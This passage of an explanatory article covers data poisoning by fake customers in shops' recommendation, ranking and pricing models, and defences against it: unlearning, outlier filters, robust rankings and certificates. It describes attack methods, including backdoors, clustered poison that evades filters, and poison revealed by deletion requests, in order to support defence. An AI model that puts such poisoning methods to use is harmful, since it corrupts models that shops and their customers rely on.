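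Such an attack is still speculative. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, one small image classifier, and poison they had built themselves. The number experiment needed at least about 500 poisoned examples. The trigger also has to be absent from the clean data. In a shop, honest customers would probably vote on some of the same brand's reviews, which might weaken the backdoor.

The shop should test the candidate model it intends to release, trained on all the data, and not just a model trained on the suspicious part. It should compare the results with and without whatever feature the suspicious events share, such as the brand name. The researchers also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the data's source before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tried this.

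### Rolling back and retraining

If a poisoned model goes live, the shop can restore the previous version within minutes, provided it has kept a copy. This restores what customers see, but the fake events stay in the training data and can affect the next retrained model unless the shop removes them. Shankar and colleagues describe a similar delayed effect in their example of the broken sound. Models trained on the faulty data would perform badly again after engineers had repaired the app, because users' behaviour would no longer match that data.

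The safest remedy is to choose a date before the attack began and retrain from the data or model saved by then. That date may have to be well before the alarm, because by the earlier estimate even a very good monitor would need about 47 days to detect ten fake bread orders a day. The shop could then run a better filter over the original log from that date on and add back the events that pass. It would still lose some honest data and might forget a recent change in demand.

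Deleting only the accounts identified as fake would preserve more data. For a forecast based on averages, this reduces the error in proportion to the share of fake orders removed. If the grocer removes eight of every ten fake orders, the long-run error falls from ten loaves to two.

Other models don't recover so smoothly. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 1% of the training images of several classifiers. Even when they identified 80% of the altered images and retrained from scratch without them, the harmful effects remained. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 of the 500 altered images. A few remaining examples can be enough to teach a model a backdoor, because nothing in the unaltered data contradicts it.

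Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which are meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. None consistently matched the results of retraining without the poisoned examples.

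The simplest method, which continues training on the clean examples, worked fairly well against general damage. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. The extra training raised it to 86.7%, compared with about 89% for full retraining. But the method usually failed against targeted attacks, even though overall accuracy looked normal. A shop that judged the repair by average accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that the poison was gone.

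Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the parameters much further than the same number of honest ones, so undoing their effect takes more computing power than the methods had. The second is that the poison seems to move the parameters in a direction that honest examples hardly affect. They found support for both explanations in simpler models.

Some unlearning methods can work from an incomplete list of poisoned examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the parameters that matter most to the flagged examples. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poison. It failed completely when they had swapped labels between two categories, and it noticeably reduced accuracy when it did remove the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that handles unusual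 examples better and improves the results. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success against poison varies significantly with the type of attack and its settings.

Attackers can also exploit deletion. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which some false examples hide the effect of the others. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the company to delete the hiding examples, for instance under a privacy law, and the remaining poison takes effect. A shop might trigger the same effect itself by removing fake accounts it had caught or subtracting returned orders. The experiments used image classifiers, so we don't know whether fake customers could do this to a shop. A shop can reduce the risk by repeating all its tests on the model after any large deletion, as it would for a new candidate.

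## Learning rules that limit the damage from fakes that get through

Even a shop that filters its events, waits for orders to settle and tests every new model will train on some fakes. The harm they do depends on the rule that turns data into a model. Averages are the simplest example. Suppose a marketplace asks buyers how many days a seller took to deliver, and 100 reports come in. Real buyers' answers range evenly from two to six days, while fake customers working for a rival all report 60. The marketplace could use the mean, the median (the middle value) or a trimmed mean, which here leaves out the lowest 10% and highest 10% of the reports.

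| Share of fakes | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 days | 4.0 days | 4.0 days |
| 5% | 6.8 days | 4.1 days | 4.1 days |
| 55% | 34.8 days | 60.0 days | 35.7 days |

With 5% fakes, the mean is almost three days too high. If the fakes reported 600 days instead of 60, the mean would rise to almost 34, but the median and the trimmed mean would stay at 4.1. The median depends on how many reports lie above it, not on how far above it they are. The trimmed mean leaves out all five fakes, along with the five slowest real deliveries.

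With 55% fakes, all three fail, and the median does worst because it equals the fakes' answer. The trimmed mean starts to break down much earlier, once fakes exceed the 10% of reports it cuts from the top. No rule that uses only the reports could solve a fake majority, because the same 100 reports could come from 55 honest customers of a very slow seller and 45 fake customers hired by the seller.

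A few fake accounts can form a majority. If a new seller has five real reports, six fakes are enough. Even a minority of fakes can shift the median, depending on how a shop groups its data. Ten fake orders a day are only 9% of the grocer's orders, but they raise every daily total, so the median of the last 30 daily totals would be about 110, the same as the mean.

### Outlier filters inside online learning

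A classifier learns a weight for each feature of its examples, so a robust average doesn't directly protect it. One alternative is to reject unusual examples just before each update. Wang and colleagues, who defined the add-only versions of the semi-online and fully-online attackers, studied four such defences. Their classifier uses logistic regression and updates after every example:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error on the newest example

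With two classes, which we can label +1 and −1, this works out as:

new weights = old weights + η × label × features × p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. An example labelled +1 pushes the weights in the direction of its features, and one labelled −1 pushes them the opposite way. The larger p is, the stronger the push. An attacker who wants a particular set of weights can send examples whose features point from the current weights towards the desired ones.

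The simplest defence is a size limit, which rejects any example whose features are too large overall. This limits how far one fake can push the weights, but not in which direction. Wang and colleagues prove that a simple attack always succeeds against it, and that the number of fakes needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. If every ten fakes halve the remaining distance to the attacker's goal, covering 99% of the original distance takes about 66 fakes, and covering 99.99%, which is a hundred times closer, takes about 133. When the limit is already small, halving it roughly doubles the number of fakes needed, but also rejects more genuine examples.

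Under a labelling oracle, the attacker supplies an example and the shop's staff or software supply the label. How well this works depends on which labelled examples the attacker can obtain. Suppose a spammer wants a filter to treat the word "prize" as harmless. If reviewers mark every email containing the word as spam, each new example moves the word's weight further towards spam, so sending more emails won't help. If reviewers accept newsletters about school prizes, the spammer can send hundreds of those. In the paper's terms, poisoning is impossible if no combination of the updates the attacker can cause moves the model towards the attacker's goal. It is fast if the attacker can cause updates of any small size in exactly the right direction. In intermediate cases, poisoning can be anything from impossible to fast.

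The other two defences compare each example with the centre of its class, which the shop calculates from clean data that the attacker can't change. Suppose genuine orders average 3 on a fraud detector's main feature and fraudulent orders average −3. A fraudster wants to make this feature's weight negative so that the detector confuses the two. If the filter accepts only examples within 2 of their class's centre, every accepted order labelled genuine has a positive value and pushes the weight up. Every accepted order labelled fraudulent has a negative value and a negative label, so it also pushes the weight up. The fraudster therefore can't make the weight negative, however many orders they submit. If the filter accepts examples within 4 of the centre, the fraudster can submit an order labelled genuine with a value of −1, which pushes the weight down.

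The distance-to-centre defence is hard to set tightly because it measures distance across all features. If orders also have 100 irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical genuine order lies about ten units from its centre. A filter loose enough to accept that order will also accept the fraudster's. The slab defence ignores the irrelevant features because it measures an example's distance from its centre only along the line between the two centres. In the experiments, it could make the attacker's goal unreachable while keeping 70% to 80% of the genuine examples.

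An attacker might still get past the slab defence by teaching the model an exception for a rare feature, such as one customer's address, because the defence ignores differences that don't separate the two classes on average. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that tried to reverse the whole model and left targeted attacks to later work.

### Why easy problems are easier to defend

Honest examples keep correcting the model during a fully-online attack, so the damage depends partly on how difficult the learning problem is. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases in which the model's only defense is a size limit and the attacker adds one fake for every ten honest examples.

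In the easy case, the only feature is always 1 or −1 and gives the right answer by itself. A fake can make the model wrong, but the next honest example corrects it. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples.

The hard case has 10,000 features, and each honest example contains only one of them. About 1,000 fakes arrive between two honest examples with the same feature. A fake can contain all the features and, within the size limit, push each weight by up to 0.01, so 1,000 fakes can outweigh the single honest example, which pushes the weight by at most 1. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. Fake customers could attempt this only where one event can carry many features, such as a review with a large vocabulary.

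Experiments with real data followed the same pattern. With 10% fakes at random positions, the model made the fewest errors on a medical dataset with nine features and the most on film reviews with 100 features. Errors on images with 784 features fell in between, probably because the images in each class were similar. Against the weaker defences, the attack on the film reviews caused more errors than there were fakes. The slab defence worked best on all the datasets. The best threshold usually kept 70% or 90% of the genuine examples, because a stricter filter slowed learning and a looser one let the attack through.

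Outlier filters can be less effective when a shop trains on all its data at once. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks for this offline setting that got past several common filters. One technique was to place false examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. With 3% false data, the attacks raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%. When Wang and colleagues adapted one of these attacks to online learning, it didn't work, because it ignored the order in which the model receives its examples. A shop should therefore test its filter against attacks designed for the way it trains its model.

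### Rankings that allow for F fakes

Neither medians nor outlier filters help much with clicks. If 3% of viewers click on a product, the median viewer doesn't, and a single false click looks like any other. But each visitor can change a product's count by at most one click, so F fakes among m viewers can move its click rate by at most about F/m. Golrezaei and colleagues use this fact in FAR (Fake-Aware Ranking), which doesn't try to identify the fakes. FAR gives each product's click rate a margin of error:

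margin = √(ln(2n²T²) / m) + F/m

Here n is the number of products and T is the number of visitors the shop expects. The first part allows for chance, and the second for the most that F fakes could have done. FAR records that product A beats product B only when the lower end of A's range is at least as high as the upper end of B's. From then on, it always ranks A above B. Until it has established which of two products is better, it puts the one with fewer views first, so fakes can't easily make a product disappear.

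In the earlier example, about 760 fakes were enough to make a UCB algorithm hide product A, which every real customer wanted, from a million visitors. If the shop uses FAR with F set to 760 and faces the same attack, each product has 380 views by the time the fakes leave. A's click rate is zero and B's is 50%, but the margins are so wide that FAR records nothing and keeps alternating between them. After about 5,400 views each, A's click rate has recovered to 93% while B's is still 50%, and their ranges no longer overlap. FAR then keeps A on top. The shop loses about 2,500 clicks instead of almost half a million.

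This protection loses clicks even when nobody attacks. With F set to 760, FAR would need about 4,500 views of each product and would lose about 2,250 clicks, compared with about 240 with F set to zero. But with F at zero, 1,000 fakes following the same plan could make FAR record that B beats A. FAR never withdraws a finding, so a shop that underestimates F can end up with a permanently wrong ranking.

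Theorem 2 states that FAR's expected regret is at most of this order:

n² × F + the sum, over all pairs of products, of ln(nT) / gap

The gap is the difference between the two products' click probabilities. If the products and gaps stay the same, the regret grows with log T + F, but the hidden constants are large. For ten products, the proof allows a loss of up to about 360 clicks per fake. The researchers' simulated shop had about 20,000 fakes among two million visitors, so the proof would allow a loss of more than seven million clicks, even though each visitor can click at most once. The simulation is therefore much better evidence than the theorem for a shop of that size.

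### Learning without knowing F

FORC (Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning) removes the need to know F. It runs several learners side by side and picks one at random for each visitor. The first serves about half the visitors, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A shop that expects a million visitors runs about 20 learners.

The tenth learner gets one visitor in 1,024, so if there are 760 fakes, it will probably receive no more than two of them. A small, fixed margin is enough to protect it. But it gets fewer than 1,000 of the million visitors, so it would learn far too slowly by itself.

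The learners therefore share their findings. When a rarely used learner finds that A beats B, all the more frequently used ones adopt that finding. If one of them had already found that B beats A, the two findings contradict each other, so FORC shuts down the learner that favored B and every learner used more frequently than it. The next surviving learner takes over their visitors.

Data also moves in the other direction, from the first nine learners to the tenth, but the tenth counts each of their observations as only 1/1,024 of one of its own. The 760 fakes together therefore count as less than one observation, while hundreds of thousands of real visitors still add the equivalent of hundreds of useful observations.

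Theorem 3 gives FORC a regret of order F × log T, plus a term of order log² T that remains even without fakes, again for fixed products and gaps. This guarantee is weaker than FAR's, but FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR in 100 simulations, even though FAR had information about the number of fakes. After 50,000 visitors, FORC's first learner still ranked the two promoted products at the top. By 150,000, the fourth learner had enough data to show that the best product beat one of them, and FORC shut the first learner down. FAR needed many more real customers before its wide margins stopped overlapping. UCB did better than both at the start, when its ranking had already settled into an order that was wrong but not terrible.

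The simulation used narrower margins than the theorems, for example F/2 instead of F for FAR, and nearly all its fakes came early. The theorems also assume that real customers look through the list from the top and that every product's click probability stays constant. A rain jacket may get more clicks than a sun hat in March and fewer in July, but FAR would keep the jacket on top.

### Prices and preferences learned from false signals

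A shop can also learn prices from its customers. Suppose all real customers would pay up to $70 for a jacket, and the shop searches for this value between $0 and $100, starting at $50. If a fake customer declines, which requires no spending, the shop concludes that the jacket is worth less than $50 and never tries a higher price. It then earns at least $20 less than it could on every later sale.

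The shop could repeat each test 2F + 1 times and follow the majority, but the loss from fakes would then be multiplied by the number of tests. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm that sets a price for each product or customer from a list of features and learns only from whether a sale follows. Its regret bound adds the loss from F false signals to the ordinary loss from learning over T rounds, whereas the best earlier bound multiplied F by log log T. For a million rounds, log log T is only about 2.6, so the practical gain may be smaller than the theoretical one.

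In a simplified version of the algorithm, the shop also learns whether each price was close to the true value. It keeps 2F + 1 separate sets of past observations and uses each set to make a cautious estimate of what the next customer would pay. F false signals can spoil at most F sets, which is always a minority, so the shop again takes the median and charges that price. If F is 2 and the estimates are $68, $69, $69, $95 and $99, it charges $69, even though two of the estimates are badly wrong. The full algorithm needs more sets because, without the extra information, some of its own poor guesses also end up in them.

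If F is unknown, the algorithm keeps one set and tests it at random. Sometimes it charges slightly more than its estimate, and if the customer buys, the estimate was too low. At other times it charges the estimate or slightly less, and a refusal suggests the estimate was too high. After such a purchase or refusal, it discards the set and starts collecting again.

These tests add regret of order log² T, and Castiglioni and Stradi prove that this can't be much lower. Even for a single product with no features, no algorithm that doesn't know F can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, a regret of order F plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. Suppose fakes refuse every price above $50 at first, so a jacket worth $100 looks like one worth $50. The shop can discover the deception only by trying higher prices, and if the jacket really is worth $50, each attempt loses a sale.

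The pricing model greatly simplifies a real shop. It assumes that a jacket's features, and any known features of the customer, determine exactly what the customer will pay, so an honest customer refuses only when the price is above that amount. When F is unknown, the model also assumes that the attacker decides, before the algorithm draws its price, whether to interfere. In a real shop, a fake customer sees the price first and can behave honestly whenever a lie would achieve little.

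*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) allows an attacker who sees the price before acting, and assumes only that similar products have similar values. The algorithm groups similar products, tests both ends of each group's estimated price range, and restarts the search if a result contradicts the estimate. The guarantee is much weaker, however. For products with one feature, each false signal can add a loss of order √T, which is about 1,000 times the typical price, ignoring constants, if T is a million.

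Contradictions also help a recommender that learns from a customer's choices. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner that suggests a selection of items and then sees the selection the customer makes. If the customer takes A when they could have taken B instead, the learner infers that the customer values A more. Choices that put A above B, B above C and C above A can't all be honest, so the learner discards its conclusions and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new false choice, so F false choices can cause at most F restarts.

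The regret in this setting doesn't grow with T. But the proof requires that the honest customer always makes the best choice according to fixed preferences and values no two items equally. The available selections must also have a structure called M-convexity, which lets a customer find the best selection by swapping one item at a time. Choosing three products from a list has this structure, but many other decisions don't.

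### What no learning rule can avoid

The table compares these guarantees, ignoring constants and, for Zuo's bound, some logarithms. T is the number of rounds, and d is the number of features, except in the last row, where it is the number of items. For FAR and FORC, the products and the gaps between them are fixed.

| Algorithm | Must know F? | Regret grows with | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
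| FAR | Yes | F + log T | Constant click probabilities; customers start at the top |
| FORC | No | F × log T + log² T | The same |
| Pricing, Castiglioni and Stradi | Yes | F × d + d² × log T | Features determine exactly what the customer will pay |
| Pricing, Castiglioni and Stradi | No | F × d + d² × log T + d × log² T | The same; attacker acts before the price is drawn |
| Pricing with one feature, Zuo | No | √T + F × √T | Similar products have similar values |
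| Choices, Oki and Sakaue | No | (F + 1) × d × log d | Honest customer always makes the best choice; M-convex selections |

In every row, the regret grows at least in proportion to F, and in settings like these a better algorithm can't remove this dependence. Zuo argues that if the attacker flips each of the first F signals with a probability of one half, those signals become coin tosses. They contain no information the learner can use, so it will have lost something in most of those F rounds. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization*, whose lower bound for resource allocation has the same form, also provides an algorithm with a regret of order F + √T. Over a million periods, √T is 1,000, so fakes would become the main source of loss once there were more than about 1,000 of them.

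These guarantees are therefore most useful when fakes become a smaller share of visitors over time. If fakes stay at 1% of visitors, F grows in proportion to T, and so does the loss that FAR's theorem allows. The average loss per visitor may then never fall to zero.

Recommenders that resist manipulation also lose some of the information honest customers give them. In *The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) consider a recommender that limits the damage an attacker with n accounts can do to its predictions to c units. They prove that it must discard useful information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. An honest newcomer's first ratings can look exactly like those of a fake account that is still building trust, so the recommender has to be cautious with both.

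The influence limiter, an earlier design by Resnick and Sami, gives a new account little influence and increases it as the account's ratings prove useful for predicting other people's. Because the amount of information lost grows logarithmically, stronger protection doesn't add much to it. If c is 1, raising n from 1,000 to a million only doubles the loss. But customers who rate only two or three products may never earn enough influence for their ratings to matter.

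### Certificates for attacks limited in time

Most of these regret bounds describe how losses grow but not how large they will be in a particular shop. A certificate gives a proven limit on how much any attack of a stated kind could affect a particular model or one of its answers.

Most certificates hold only if the number of fakes stays below a limit, which is a problem when one person can open thousands of accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) allows any number of fakes and instead limits an attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time between its first and last fakes. The method requires only that attackers can't forge the dates of their examples, which is reasonable if the shop's own servers record when events arrive.

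The defence, called temporal aggregation, trains a new model in each period and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose a shop has 24 models, each trained on one month of data, and 20 classify a review as spam while four classify it as genuine. An attack that began within the last seven months can have affected only the seven newest models. Even if all seven changed from "spam" to "genuine", "spam" would still win 13 to 11, so the shop can certify this answer against any attack that began in that period.

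If each model trained on three months of data instead, one month of fakes would enter the training data of three models. A four-month attack could then affect six models rather than four, and the certificates would cover only shorter attacks.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting almost 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost into 41 categories, with simulated monthly updates over nearly six years. Using 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could certify a sizeable share of the correct answers against attacks that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The accuracy was only slightly lower than that of a single model trained on the latest month, but that single model was right only 54% of the time.

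Voting also slows adaptation to honest change. If customers start to use a product in a new way, 12 or 13 monthly models have to learn this before the majority shifts, which takes about a year. Relying on old data can greatly reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained a single model on headlines from the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, although on college news it rose from 42% to 57%. Daily models would adapt within about two weeks, but each would have much less data, and the certificates would cover attacks lasting days rather than months.

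### Certificates for attackers who adapt

A seller who buys fake clicks all year can outlast these time limits. Bose and colleagues' certificates can apply to such a seller, even one who reacts to every model update. The certificates hold however long the fakes continue, but only if the fakes' values stay within a fixed range.

A simplified version of the jacket example shows what such a guarantee means. Suppose real sales are exactly 20 a day, the shop rejects any figure above 60, and 5% of the daily figures are false. With a learning rate of 0.1, the most damaging long-run strategy, even for an attacker who watches every update, is to make every false figure 60. The estimate then averages 22, and its typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 2.8 jackets. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the typical error only to 2.1, because the fakes still pull the average up by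 two jackets.

To prove such a limit for every possible strategy, Bose and colleagues give each possible state of the model a score. They then look for a number B that satisfies this condition in every state and for every permitted fake:

current loss + expected score after the next update − current score ≤ B

Over a long period, the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed B. A poor choice of scores gives a limit that is valid but too high to be useful, so the method searches for the scores that make B smallest.

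The researchers worked this out for averages and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. They tested classifiers that separated pairs of images, such as the digits 1 and 7, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also tested a linear model that predicted people's ratings of chatbot answers. In the image tests, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit. That limit applies to hinge loss, which is never smaller than the error rate, so a certified hinge loss of 0.2, for example, would guarantee an average error rate of at most 20%.

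A shop can also use the certificate to choose its settings. Bose and colleagues use similar datasets with known right answers to pick the learning rate and other settings that minimise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified loss. A larger multiple gives more protection but usually reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack.

The guarantee covers long-run averages, so it is less useful to a shop that places one large order a season. In the jacket example, a single fake report can immediately raise the estimate by four, and several in a row can raise it much further. An attacker who sends all the fakes in one week also violates the assumption that every data point is equally likely to be fake. The certificates do not cover deep neural networks, such as the language models that companies train on users' ratings. The researchers leave those networks to future work.

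*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that guarantees of this kind need some restriction on the attacker. If an attacker can poison a fixed share of the tasks that a model learns one after another, using unlimited noise or shifted patterns, no defence can guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer. The paper offers one defence against attacks that are rare but unlimited in size, and another against attacks that are frequent but limited in size. A shop can enforce a size limit itself, for instance by capping the quantity that counts from one order, but it cannot limit how long an attack lasts.
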